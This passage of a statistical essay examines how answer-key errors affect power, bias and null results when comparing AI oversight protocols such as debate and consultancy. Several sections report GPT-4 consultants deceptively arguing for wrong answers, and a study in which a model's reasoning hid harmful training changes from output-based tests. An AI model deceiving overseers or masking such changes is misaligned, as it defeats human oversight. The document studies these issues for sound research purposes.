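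Suppose again that only debate is right on 20% of questions and only consultancy on 10%, so ψ is 0.30 and Δ is 0.10. With a perfect key, the study needs 234 questions. When the protocols disagree on a two-option question, a key error only switches which one is marked right, so ψ stays at 0.30 and only the gap in the formula shrinks.

| Key error rate | Expected wins per 100 questions (debate, consultancy) | Expected gap | Questions for 80% power | Power with 234 questions |
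|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20, 10 | 10 points | 234 | 80% |
| 5% | 19.5, 10.5 | 9 points | 289 | 71% |
| 10% | 19, 11 | 8 points | 366 | 61% |
| 20% | 18, 12 | 6 points | 652 | 39% |

The multipliers are 1.24, 1.56 and 2.79, almost exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)². The paired design avoids the extra variance because a wrong entry on a question where the judges agree affects both scores equally and cancels out. In an unpaired design, the same wrong entry would raise or lower one protocol's score without changing the other's.

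Pairing also requires fewer verdicts. With a perfect key, the paired study needs 468 verdicts on 234 questions, while the unpaired study needs 582. With 10% errors in the key, the gap widens, with 732 verdicts for the paired study and 1,024 for the unpaired one. The reduction depends on how often the two protocols succeed on the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, ψ would be 38%, and the paired study would need 296 questions and 592 verdicts with a perfect key, slightly more than the unpaired study's 582. If ψ were 20%, the paired study would need only 155 questions, or 243 with 10% errors in the key.

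When each question has two options, experimenters can estimate ψ from a small pilot study without an answer key. If two judges choose different options, one must be right and the other wrong, so ψ is the share of questions on which their verdicts differ.

The calculation also shows roughly what existing experiments could detect. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. If two protocols judge the same 128 questions and disagree on 30% of them, the chance of detecting a true 10-point gap is about 54% with a perfect key and 38% with a key that has random errors in 10% of its answers.

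### Paired questions with more than two options

With more than two answer options, key errors change the disagreement rate as well as the gap. Suppose debate gives the true answer, consultancy gives a false one, and the key lists a different false answer. Both verdicts then score zero, and the disagreement disappears from the data. A key error can also create a disagreement. If the two judges choose different false answers and the key lists one of them, the judge who chose it appears to win.

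The simplest case is free-form answers, if false answers never match the key. Every wrong entry then turns a question into a tie. With 10% errors, the measured ψ falls from 30% to 27% and the gap from 10 points to 9. The study needs 260 questions (234 divided by 0.9), because the errors have the same effect as discarding a tenth of the questions.

With four options, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two judges make the same mistake. If they choose independently and evenly among the false options, and the key's errors are also evenly spread, the measured ψ is about 28.4% and the study needs about 295 questions. A 10% error rate in the key therefore raises the number of questions needed by 56% with two options, 26% with four and 11% with free answers. Simplifying questions to two options makes judging easier to organise, but a poor key then adds more to the number of questions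 needed.

### Adding judges instead of questions

Recruiting another judge is often easier than writing another question, so experimenters may want several judges to see each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how much this helps. It was written for comparing language models, but it applies to protocols too:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / Δ².

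The formula splits the chance variation in a paired comparison into two parts. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the protocols varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much verdicts on the same question vary under each protocol, because judges differ or an AI judge answers differently across runs. K_A and K_B are the numbers of verdicts per question. Extra verdicts shrink the σ² terms but do not change ω².

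Extra judges don't correct the key either. Suppose that on some question 90% of judges find the truth after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, but the key's entry is wrong. The scores will be about 10% and 40%, so debate will appear to trail by 30 points. Using 100 judges per protocol instead of one lets the experimenters measure that deficit much more precisely, but it still has the wrong sign.

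In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap that 198 questions can detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. If these were two-option questions and a random 10% of the key were wrong, the smallest detectable true gaps would be about 17 and 9.5 points. With unlimited answers, the figure would still be 8.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a perfect key. The noisy key raises the smallest detectable gap by roughly a quarter however many answers each model gives per question, because a reversed entry changes the direction of a question's gap without changing its size.

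Experimenters can sometimes remove the variation between an AI judge's runs without collecting repeat verdicts. If the judge answers without writing out its reasoning, they can read the probability it assigns to each option and use that as the score. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get the same effect. Doing so can change the model's average score and increase the variation between questions. In a true-or-false example where the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0% to 100%, removing the randomness this way triples the variance between questions.

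Collecting several verdicts on one question also makes a study look more precise than it is. Khan and colleagues collected about 20 verdicts per question, so one reversed entry in the answer key would reverse about 20 scores at once. A formula that treats the verdicts as independent would count this as about 20 unrelated mistakes. A clustered standard error corrects for this by allowing scores on the same question to be correlated.

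Questions about the same text also form clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, tripling it leaves a study only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%. Experiments with several questions per QuALITY story could fall anywhere in this range. Their planners should count stories as well as questions, particularly if one person wrote all the answers for a story and may have misread it.

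### What happens when only significant gaps get attention

A noisy key makes significant results rarer, and those that do occur overstate the average observed gap by more. Suppose 20% of the key's entries are wrong and the experimenters keep the 291 questions per protocol that would be enough with a perfect key. The observed gap averages 6 points across studies, but a study's gap must reach about 7.7 points to be significant. Only a third of studies reach that threshold, and their gaps average about 10 points.

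If the experimenters then divide by the attenuation factor of 0.6, they will report about 17 points for a true gap of 10. The correction overstates the gap because selection has already replaced the typical measured gap of 6 points with an unusually large one.

| Key error rate | Average gap in all studies | Average gap in significant studies | The same, divided by 1 − 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
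| 5% | 9 points | 10.9 points | 12.1 points |
| 10% | 8 points | 10.7 points | 13.3 points |
| 20% | 6 points | 10.3 points | 17.2 points |

The average significant gap barely changes from row to row, because the significance threshold stays between 7 and 8 points however many errors the key contains. With 20% errors, the uncorrected average of 10.3 points is almost exactly right, but only because the shrinkage from key errors happens to cancel the inflation from selecting significant results at this sample size. With 100 questions per protocol, significant gaps would average about 17 points before the correction and 28 after it.

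Statisticians call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. In the last row of the table it is about 1.7, and dividing by 0.6 leaves it unchanged because the division enlarges the typical result and the lucky one by the same factor. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the ratio is always above 1 and falls as power rises. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a clinical trial of median power overestimates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average when it reaches significance. For comparisons of accuracy, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that exaggeration grows with smaller test sets, smaller true gaps and lower agreement between the two systems.

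In a small or noisy study, only a large estimate can be significant, so its size is weak evidence about the true effect. People have nonetheless long been tempted to adjust significant results upwards. Gelman (2017) describes how the economist James Heckman defended studies of early childhood programmes by pointing out that their small samples worked against finding any effect, which implied that effects large enough to show up anyway must be real and substantial. Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

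Loken and Gelman's *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (*Science*, 2017) argued that in small, noisy studies, measurement error can make statistically significant estimates larger. In *Deconstructing 'Measurement error and the replication crisis'*, Haslbeck at first read this as a claim about all estimates, which would be false, but later learned from Loken and Gelman that they meant only significant ones.

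The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes even the narrower claim. In *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (Replication Index, 2023), he argues that the original simulation favoured the noisy measure because it selected for significance on that measure but not on the perfect one. He simulated two laboratories looking for the same weak correlation with 50 participants each. Noise made up 20% of the variation in one laboratory's outcome measure and 50% in the other's. Among significant results, the laboratory with the better measure reported the larger correlation 51% of the time, so the noisier measure did not produce larger estimates.

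Schimmack is right about observed accuracy gaps, and Loken and Gelman are right about corrected ones. The significant observed gaps average 11.2 points with a perfect key and 10.3 with a 20% error rate, so the noise does not enlarge them. After correction, their average rises from 11.2 to 17.2 as the error rate goes from zero to 20%. Schimmack found the same pattern for effects that noise leaves unbiased but makes more variable, and a corrected gap is an estimate of this kind. He also agrees on the practical point, writing in Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) that researchers may say a better measure would probably have given a stronger correlation, but not that the true correlation is stronger than the one they observed.

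Reporting a confidence interval guards against the worst misreadings. For an observed gap of 10.3 points with 291 questions per protocol and a 20% key error rate, the corrected interval runs from about 4 to 30 points. That range contains the true value of 10, and it is too wide for readers to put much weight on the corrected estimate of 17 in the middle.

A noisy key also makes a significant result more likely to be a false alarm, because studies detect fewer real gaps while the 5% false-alarm rate stays the same. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* reports this effect in epidemiology. In one of its simulations, where most hypotheses were false, misclassification raised the median share of false findings from 21% to 25%. Suppose half of all protocol comparisons involve a true 10-point gap and the other half involve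 no gap. With 291 questions per protocol, about 6% of significant results are false alarms under a perfect key, and about 13% are when a fifth of the key is wrong.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox*, which addresses the same combination of shrinkage and selection in psychology and neuroscience, recommends larger samples and registering the analysis in advance. Larger samples also work here. With 989 questions per protocol, the study with 20% key errors regains its 80% power. Significant gaps then average 6.7 points, and dividing by 0.6 to correct for the shrinkage gives 11.2 points, the same as with 291 questions and a perfect key.

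## What does it mean when a comparison finds no difference?

A null comparison is one that finds no statistically significant gap. The protocols may be equally accurate, they may differ by too little to matter, or the study may be unable to detect a difference that matters. The confidence interval often distinguishes these cases, but the p-value doesn't.

Suppose nobody would switch protocols for a gap of less than 5 points. An interval from −2 to +2 points then rules out every gap worth acting on, although no study can establish that the gap is exactly zero. An interval from −15 to +10 leaves open that debate is much better than consultancy, much worse, or the same. Several published comparisons of debate that found no difference have intervals about as wide as the second one, and errors in the answer key explain only a small part of that width.

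### Arguments for judges who could read the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. 194 online workers then answered the questions, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the round, workers saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. They did best with the extracts and no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

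A real debate includes replies, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They got 74.8% of the questions right without arguments, 72.8% with arguments on both sides, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.

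These percentages count abstentions as failures. On the questions judges answered, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers changed the incentives to encourage abstaining, the 3-point difference disappeared. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy in either case.

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, which goes further than their data allow. The degrees of freedom in their analysis correspond to only 13 judges, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. Judges in the baseline also had the extracts the writers picked out and could search the story themselves, so the experiment measured only what arguments add for a judge who already has good evidence. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from their judges, who then depended on the debaters for evidence as well as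 argument.

Parrish and colleagues wrote that the earlier, single-turn experiment was not strong evidence against the usefulness of debate in general, and both experiments are better read that way.

### Debates between AI systems

Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued and people judged. Accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy. They write in their introduction that they "find no difference" between the two. They are more careful in their results, where they write that the accuracies are similar and that they did not detect a significant difference.

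The 95% interval for debate's lead over consultancy runs from about −15 to +10 points. Dividing by 0.85 to correct for errors in the answer key, a factor based on the debaters' ratings of the key, widens the interval to about −17 to +12. With or without the correction, the results are consistent with anything from a large advantage for consultancy to a sizeable one for debate.

The data also don't establish that debate helped less with AI debaters than with human ones. Debate led by 10 points when people argued and trailed by 2 when GPT-4 did. Only the first result was significant, but a direct test of whether the two gaps differ gives a p-value of about 0.15.

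The best evidence for a small gap comes from how the sessions went. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 consultants, judges were right 87% of the time when the model argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because its deception was clumsy enough to give the answer away. A debate opponent is there to expose a deceptive expert, and judges needed little help exposing GPT-4. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much evidence as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

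These details make it plausible that debate had little or no advantage with this debater. They don't support a general conclusion about AI debate, and Michael and colleagues don't draw one. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model may not yet have matched people at deception and argument, or that their prompts didn't bring out its full ability. Khan and colleagues later found a 10-point lead for debate with AI debaters and human judges on the same dataset.

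### A rise with a p-value of 1.0

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question improves people's answers to a related one. A participant might read a debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Of 89 participants, 50.6% answered correctly before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The reported p-value is 1.0, which seems to mean that the rise of almost 8 points is no evidence that the debate helped.

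Two features of the analysis explain the adjusted p-value of 1. First, the questions before and after the debate were different, so the researchers tested whether 58.4% differs from the 50% that guessing would produce, rather than testing the rise. Second, they adjusted the p-value for the many other tests in the study using the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and caps the result at 1. For 52 correct answers out of 89, the unadjusted p-value is about 0.14, so multiplying it by eight is enough to reach the cap.

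The adjustment is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but an adjusted p-value of 1.0 doesn't mean the data perfectly match what we'd expect if there were no effect. The 95% interval for accuracy after the debate runs from 49% to 67%. A rough interval for the rise in accuracy runs from −4 to +20 points, and the rise may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

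Carro and colleagues write in their summary that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics". They base this partly on a comparison that found no clear difference. Participants who answered a related question were correct 58.4% of the time, and those who answered the question under debate were correct 57.6% of the time. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 percentage points, so the benefit might transfer fully or hardly at all.

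The study's consultancy result also has an adjusted p-value of 1.0. Accuracy among 80 participants fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which Carro and colleagues report as no improvement. A rough interval for the change is −17 to +12 points. Consultancy may well be useless here, but the data are also consistent with a gain of 10 points.

Nobody has measured the error rate of this study's answer key. The researchers wrote the true and false statements from sources they considered reliable, and no domain experts checked the statements. If 10% of the entries were wrong at random, correcting for them would increase the estimated rise from 7.9 to 9.8 points and widen its interval to about −5 to +25, leaving the result as inconclusive as before.

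### Can errors in the key explain a null result?

Random errors in the answer key are seldom enough to hide an advantage for debate, though researchers who expected debate to win may suspect they did. Such errors shrink the expected difference between protocols, but the better protocol still has the higher expected score unless at least half the entries are wrong.

In the GPT-4 sessions, debate trailed by 2 points. If its true lead were 10 points and errors in the answer key multiplied that lead by 0.85, the expected measured lead would be 8.5 points. The errors would then explain 1.5 points of the 12-point gap between the true lead and the measured result, and chance would have to explain the other 10.5.

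Errors in a two-option key would shrink a true 10-point gap to an expected 2 points only if 40% of the key were wrong, which gives a factor of 0.2. The debaters who rated the QuALITY answers doubted 13% of them, and most of those were disputable rather than clearly wrong. Of the keys discussed earlier, only the one for MMLU's virology questions has a factor near 0.2.

Errors in the answer key make it more likely that the better protocol will score lower. If true accuracy is 80% for debate and 70% for the other protocol, and each is tested on 100 questions, debate will score lower in about 4% of studies with a perfect key and about 9% with a key that is 10% wrong. With 291 questions per protocol, those figures fall to about 0.2% and 1.5%. A noisy key can therefore contribute to a result in the wrong direction, but mainly in studies small enough to produce one even with a perfect key.

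Random errors in the answer key also shrink measured harm. If the arguments in the two-turn experiment really did make judges slightly worse, these errors made the harm look smaller than it was. Correcting a measured deficit for key errors therefore makes the deficit larger and its interval wider.

Errors in the answer key could hide or reverse debate's lead if they are concentrated on the questions where debate does better than the other protocol. But anyone who attributes a null result to the key needs evidence of such a pattern, and a high overall error rate is not that evidence.

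### How strongly a null result counts against a gap

Errors in the answer key make a null result weaker evidence that two protocols are equally accurate. If they are equally accurate, the earlier study with 291 questions per protocol will find no significant gap 95% of the time. If their true accuracies are 80% and 70%, it will find no significant gap 20% of the time with a perfect key, and 44% of the time when 10% of the key's answers are wrong.

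With a perfect key, a null result is therefore about 4.8 times (0.95/0.20) as likely if there is no gap as it is if there is a 10-point gap. With the noisy key, it is about 2.2 times (0.95/0.44) as likely. Someone who considers only these two possibilities, and starts by thinking them equally likely, should end up about 83% confident that there is no gap if the key is perfect and 68% confident if it is noisy. So a null result scored with a noisy key is still evidence against a 10-point gap, but weaker evidence than one scored with a perfect key.

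A small sample weakens the evidence more than this key does. With 100 questions per protocol, the ratio is about 1.5 with a perfect key and 1.2 with one that has 10% errors, so the null result provides almost no evidence. Kenton and colleagues, who found little or no benefit from debate on tasks without hidden information, used 128 questions per task.

These ratios use only the fact that a result missed significance. The size of the measured gap is more informative. With 291 questions per protocol and an answer key that is wrong on 10% of them, a measured gap has to reach about 7.4 points to be significant, and a true 10-point gap will measure 8 points on average.

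| Observed gap | Significant? | What it favours | By about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No | No gap | 9 to 1 |
| 4 points | No | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| 7 points | No | A true gap of 10 points | 5 to 1 |

Reporting all three results as "no difference" would hide that the last one is evidence for a difference. With a perfect key, an observed gap of zero would be much stronger evidence, favouring no gap by about 50 to 1.

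The same calculation can be applied to the GPT-4 sessions, where debate scored 2 points lower. After allowing for errors in the key, that result is nearly 4 times as likely if there is no true gap as it is if debate has a true 10-point lead. If the key were perfect, it would be nearly 6 times as likely. But the result is only about 1.2 times as likely with no gap as with a 3-point lead. The sessions therefore give some evidence against a large advantage for debate and almost none about a small one.

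### Power calculated from the observed gap

People sometimes try to interpret a null result by calculating the power the study would have had if the true gap equalled the observed one. For the GPT-4 sessions, that power is about 6%, which looks like proof that the study was too small.

The study was too small, but the 6% power figure doesn't show that. Once the significance threshold is fixed, power calculated this way depends only on the p-value, so any study with these sessions' p-value of about 0.74 gets the same 6%. With 100 times as many sessions and the same p-value, debate would trail by about 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +1.0. That would rule out any gap worth acting on, yet the calculated power would still be 6%.

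Statistical power calculated from the observed gap is about 50% when the p-value is exactly at the 0.05 threshold, so every comparison that finds no significant difference appears to have had less than a 50% chance of detecting one. Dividing the observed gap by the attenuation factor first doesn't help, because that leaves the p-value unchanged.

Power is informative when researchers calculate it for a gap they chose independently of the observed result. If debate truly led by 10 points, the GPT-4 sessions had less than a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant lead.

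Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants across ten groups to detect whether a protocol's effect depends on people's prior beliefs. That power calculation doesn't apply to testing a single protocol against chance. With 89 participants, a true accuracy of 60% would differ significantly from 50% less than half the time, even before any adjustment for multiple tests.

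### Testing for equivalence

Medical researchers who want to show that two treatments work equally well use a test that presumes the treatments differ until the data show otherwise. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers specify a margin in advance, such as ±5 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 95% interval lies inside it. A very wide margin makes the claim meaningless, and a very narrow one requires a very large study. The GPT-4 sessions, with an interval from −15 to +10, would fail this test with any margin below 15 points.

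In a non-inferiority test, researchers try to rule out only that the new treatment is worse by more than the margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure that investigators expect to work roughly as well as the standard one. In oversight, the counterpart might be a debate with an AI judge, which would cost less than one with a human judge.

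Such tests can be inconclusive or give results that sound contradictory. Suppose the margin is 5 points. If the interval for the cheaper protocol runs from −8 to +2, the study has shown neither that the protocol is worse nor that it is good enough, a result that *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* calls potentially indeterminate. If the interval runs from −4 to −1, the cheaper protocol is both significantly worse and non-inferior, because its disadvantage is probably real but smaller than the margin.

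Random errors in the answer key are more dangerous when researchers hope to show no difference than in an ordinary comparison, because the errors shrink the observed gap. The European Medicines Agency warns that a clinical trial with little ability to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of falsely concluding that they are equivalent.

Suppose debate's true lead is exactly 5 points, with accuracies of 77.5% and 72.5%. With a perfect key and a margin of ±5 points, researchers would wrongly claim equivalence in at most 2.5% of studies. If 10% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, the expected observed lead falls to 4 points, which is inside the margin. The rate of false claims then rises to about 13% with 2,760 questions per protocol and about 34% with 10,000. Adding questions makes the problem worse because the confidence interval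 narrows around 4 points and more often fits inside the margin.

The remedy is to shrink the margin by the same factor as the gap. When 10% of the key is wrong, a margin of ±5 points on the true gap becomes ±4 on the observed gap. Dividing the interval by 0.8 and comparing it with ±5 gives the same answer. The table shows the sample size this requires when both protocols are truly 75% accurate and the researchers want an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

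| Key error rate | Margin on the observed gap | Questions per protocol | Limit on the true gap if the margin stays at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±5 | 1,580 | 5 points |
| 5% | ±4.5 | 2,070 | 5.6 points |
| 10% | ±4 | 2,760 | 6.3 points |
| 20% | ±3 | 5,310 | 8.3 points |

If nobody adjusts the margin, a large enough study would almost always claim equivalence when the true gap is below the value in the last column. Even with a perfect key, showing equivalence within 5 points takes more than five times the 291 questions needed to detect a 10-point gap.

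If the error rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.5%, the margin falls from ±4.45 to ±3.25 as the error rate rises, and only ±3.25 is safe for every error rate in that range.

All this assumes that the errors are random. Without that assumption, a key with 3% errors could in principle reduce a true 6-point gap to a measured gap of zero. No number of questions could then show that two protocols are within 5 points of each other without some knowledge of where the errors lie.

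### When key errors make equivalence harder to show

A noisy key doesn't always help someone who wants to claim equivalence. In *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error*, Kim and Goldberg (2001) studied trials of therapeutic equivalence and found that the direction and size of the effect of outcome errors depend on the kind of outcome, how the researchers define equivalence, the error rates and the true difference between the treatments.

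Errors in the answer key can keep researchers from showing that two very accurate protocols are equivalent, even when they are. Suppose both are truly 95% accurate, and the researchers use 400 questions per protocol with an unadjusted margin of ±5 points. The true gap is zero, so the errors can't shrink it. But if 10% of the key's answers are wrong, both expected scores fall to 86%. Scores vary more from question to question at that level, so the confidence interval for the gap becomes about 60% wider, and the chance of demonstrating equivalence falls from about 80% to 6%.

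How researchers define equivalence also matters. In the earlier example of protocols with accuracies of 99% and 98%, errors in the key made a halving of the error rate look like a 13% reduction. Researchers who defined equivalence by the ratio of error rates could easily declare those two protocols equivalent. If they used the difference in accuracy, the gap would be only 1 point even with a perfect key.

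### Could the study have found a difference?

Assay sensitivity is drug regulators' term for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Two drugs can look alike in a trial because both worked or because neither did. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, cites a 1985 rule for studies that set out to show that two drugs are similar. The report of such a study should assess whether the study could have detected a difference.

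The GPT-4 sessions pass part of this test. Across the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with probabilities between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no idea of the answer. They ended up right about 80% of the time under both AI protocols, significantly better than chance, so both protocols seem to have helped. But the wide interval suggests that the study could have detected a difference between two helpful protocols only if it was large.

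A third group can make a null result easier to interpret. EMA describes trials in which some patients receive the new treatment, some an established one and some a placebo. If the established treatment beats the placebo by about the usual amount, the trial was able to detect an effect of that size. The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues had this structure, with the arguments as the new treatment, the extracts as the established one and the story alone as the placebo. The extracts improved accuracy, so the experiment could detect some kinds of help. That makes its null result for the arguments more informative, although it could still have missed a benefit much smaller than that of the extracts.

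*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) builds similar checks into tests of whether further training has made a model behave worse. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan then tests "known doses", models trained on medical advice of which a chosen share is subtly harmful, to find out how large a change must be for the test to detect it. Kaplan also sets equivalence bounds in advance and, when the test finds no change, reports how large a change it could have missed.

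A comparison can find no difference even when a model has changed. In one result, a model that reasoned before answering behaved the same when up to three quarters of its training advice was harmful as when all of it was sound. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers when reasoning was switched off. In the first test, the reasoning had prevented the change from showing in the answers.

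An AI judge scores the answers in these tests, and Kaplan argues that the judge's blind spots mostly cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change. That is true of a constant bias, but random mistakes by the judge would still shrink the measured change, just as random errors in an answer key shrink the measured gap between two protocols.

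## Is it better to correct the key or to add questions?

Correcting the key is usually cheaper than adding questions when people do the judging, but the reverse is usually true when AI systems do it and suitable questions already exist. In a paired study, experimenters can make correction much cheaper by checking only the questions on which the two protocols' verdicts differ.

### What a check is worth

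The paired study in the earlier example needs 234 questions with a perfect key, or 366 if 10% of the entries are wrong at random. One correctly keyed two-option question is therefore worth about 1.56 questions from the noisy key, or 1/(1 − 2ε)² if a fraction ε of the entries are wrong.

Let c be the cost of judging one question under both protocols, and r the cost of checking its entry in the key. Correcting the whole key pays when

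(c + r)/c < 1/(1 − 2ε)².

When 10% of the key is wrong, correcting it is better than adding questions only if a check costs less than 56% of c. The limit is about 9% of c with 2% errors and 178% with 20% errors.

If people do all the work and each spends an hour, a debate takes 3 hours (two debaters and a judge) and a consultancy takes 2 (a consultant and a judge), so c is 5 hours per question. Checking an answer means reading a story for half an hour, so r is 0.5 hours and (c + r)/c is 1.1, well below 1.56. Running both protocols on 366 questions without checking the answers would take 1,830 hours, while running them on 234 questions and checking the answers would take 1,287.

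Now suppose AI systems argue and judge for $0.50 per question, and an expert charges $30 to check an entry in the answer key. A checked question then costs 61 times as much as an unchecked one. Running 366 unchecked questions costs $183, while running and checking 234 costs $7,137.

This comparison includes only the power lost to random errors. If the errors are concentrated in questions where one protocol does better, they bias the result, and a good check of the key removes that bias while adding questions does not. Checking may therefore still be worth paying for even when AI judges are cheap.

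The calculation also assumes that the checker is always right. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked whether someone comparing two classifiers, using labellers who sometimes err, should spend the budget on several labels per item and take a majority vote, or on one label each for more items. They proved that one label each is better when the budget is large enough, and found the same for small budgets by searching billions of parameter settings.

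For example, three independent labellers who are each right 90% of the time give a majority vote that is right 97.2% of the time. The paired study would then need 262 questions instead of 366, but it would use 786 labels instead of 366. If the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the majority vote improves accuracy less.

The theorem may not apply here, because *Don’t Label Twice* assumes that unlabelled items take almost no work to add. That's roughly true of running a classifier on another photograph, but in an experiment with human debaters each extra question takes hours.

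### Checking only the disagreements

Questions on which both judges pick the same option add nothing to the gap, whichever answer the key lists. Correcting only the entries where the judges disagree therefore gives the same gap, and the same significance test, as correcting the whole key.

With a disagreement rate of 30%, the verdicts differ on about 70 of 234 questions. Checking those 70 gives the study the power of 366 unchecked questions. The average cost of checking per question falls from r to ψr, so correction now pays when

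(c + ψr)/c < 1/(1 − 2ε)².

With errors in 10% of the key, checking an answer can now cost up to about 1.9 times as much as judging a question before adding questions becomes cheaper. The table compares three plans that each have 80% power. Its last column covers AI judges when someone has to write every question, at $40 per question.

| Plan | Human judges | AI judges, existing questions | AI judges, new questions |
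|---|---|---|---|
| 366 questions, no checks | 1,830 hours | $183 | $14,823 |
| 234 questions, all checked | 1,287 hours | $7,137 | $16,497 |
| 234 questions, 70 disagreements checked | 1,205 hours | $2,217 | $11,577 |

For new questions, checking everything costs more than adding questions, but checking only the disagreements costs less than either.

Targeted checking can reduce the number of labels needed even when labellers make mistakes. Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover this case, because they assume that whoever builds the test set knows nothing about the two classifiers. Suppose the experimenters in the 90% example buy a second label only where the verdicts differ, and a third only where the first two labels conflict. They then need about 355 labels for 262 questions, compared with 366 labels for the unchecked study, and have 104 fewer questions to judge.

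The partly corrected key is good for measuring the gap but still gives the wrong accuracy for each protocol. Suppose debate is truly 80% accurate and consultancy 70%, and both are right on 60% of questions. After the key is corrected on the questions where the protocols disagree, errors on the remaining questions still lower both scores by 5 points, to 75% and 65%. Reporting accuracies or comparing error rates therefore requires also checking the questions where the protocols agree, or at least a random sample of them.

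The checker must not know which protocol gave which answer. A blind check would supply the question, the source material and the options in random order. It would omit the key's entry, which might sway the checker, and the transcripts, which would reveal the protocol. Suppose 7 of the 70 disagreements are close calls that a blind checker would split evenly. A checker who favours debate and awards it all 7 would add 3 points to debate's lead.

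Rechecking a key won't settle every answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Experts reviewed each question with help from AI models. When a question was faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and other experts decided on the final version. The researchers approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, but 689 remained uncertain.

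If the same share of the 70 disagreements stayed unresolved, about 19 questions would remain, which could move the gap by 8 points in either direction. Experimenters could count these questions as ties, which would usually shrink the gap, and also report the result if all of them were decided in favor of one protocol.

### Rechecking only one protocol's errors

A researcher who believes in debate may review the answers marked wrong under debate and find that the key is wrong in several cases. Each correction is justified, but the measured gap between debate and consultancy is biased unless someone checks the answers marked wrong under consultancy just as carefully.

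In the earlier example of 100 questions, debate's true lead is 20 wins to 10. A key with 10% errors changes this to 19 to 11, because it credits two of debate's wins to consultancy and one of consultancy's to debate. Rechecking only debate's apparent errors restores its two lost wins but doesn't remove the one it was wrongly credited with. Debate then leads 21 to 9, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 10.

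| Verdicts rechecked | Measured gap when the true gap is 10 points | Measured gap when the true gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Debate's apparent errors | 12 | 3 |
| Consultancy's apparent errors | 6 | −3 |
| All disagreements | 10 | 0 |

The last column assumes that each protocol wins 15 questions. One-sided checking then creates a 3-point gap between equally accurate protocols. In a study with 234 questions, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 13%. The bias is worse if the researcher restores debate's lost points without rescoring consultancy against the corrected key. If both protocols were 75% accurate, debate would then score 77.5% and consultancy 70%.

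Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepant analysis. When a new test finds an infection that the reference test missed, they run a further test on the specimen and reclassify the patient if it confirms the infection. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* reports criticism that this selective confirmation introduces bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says experts typically advise against discrepant analysis for the same reason.

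The problem comes from rechecking only the questions where one particular protocol disagrees with the key. Rechecking the questions where the two protocols disagree with each other avoids this, because it treats both alike. Rechecking every question where either protocol disagrees with the key also gives the right gap on two-option questions, because whenever the protocols' verdicts differ, one of them must disagree with the key. But this takes more checks, about 45 per 100 questions in the example instead of 30.

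### Searching for wrong entries automatically

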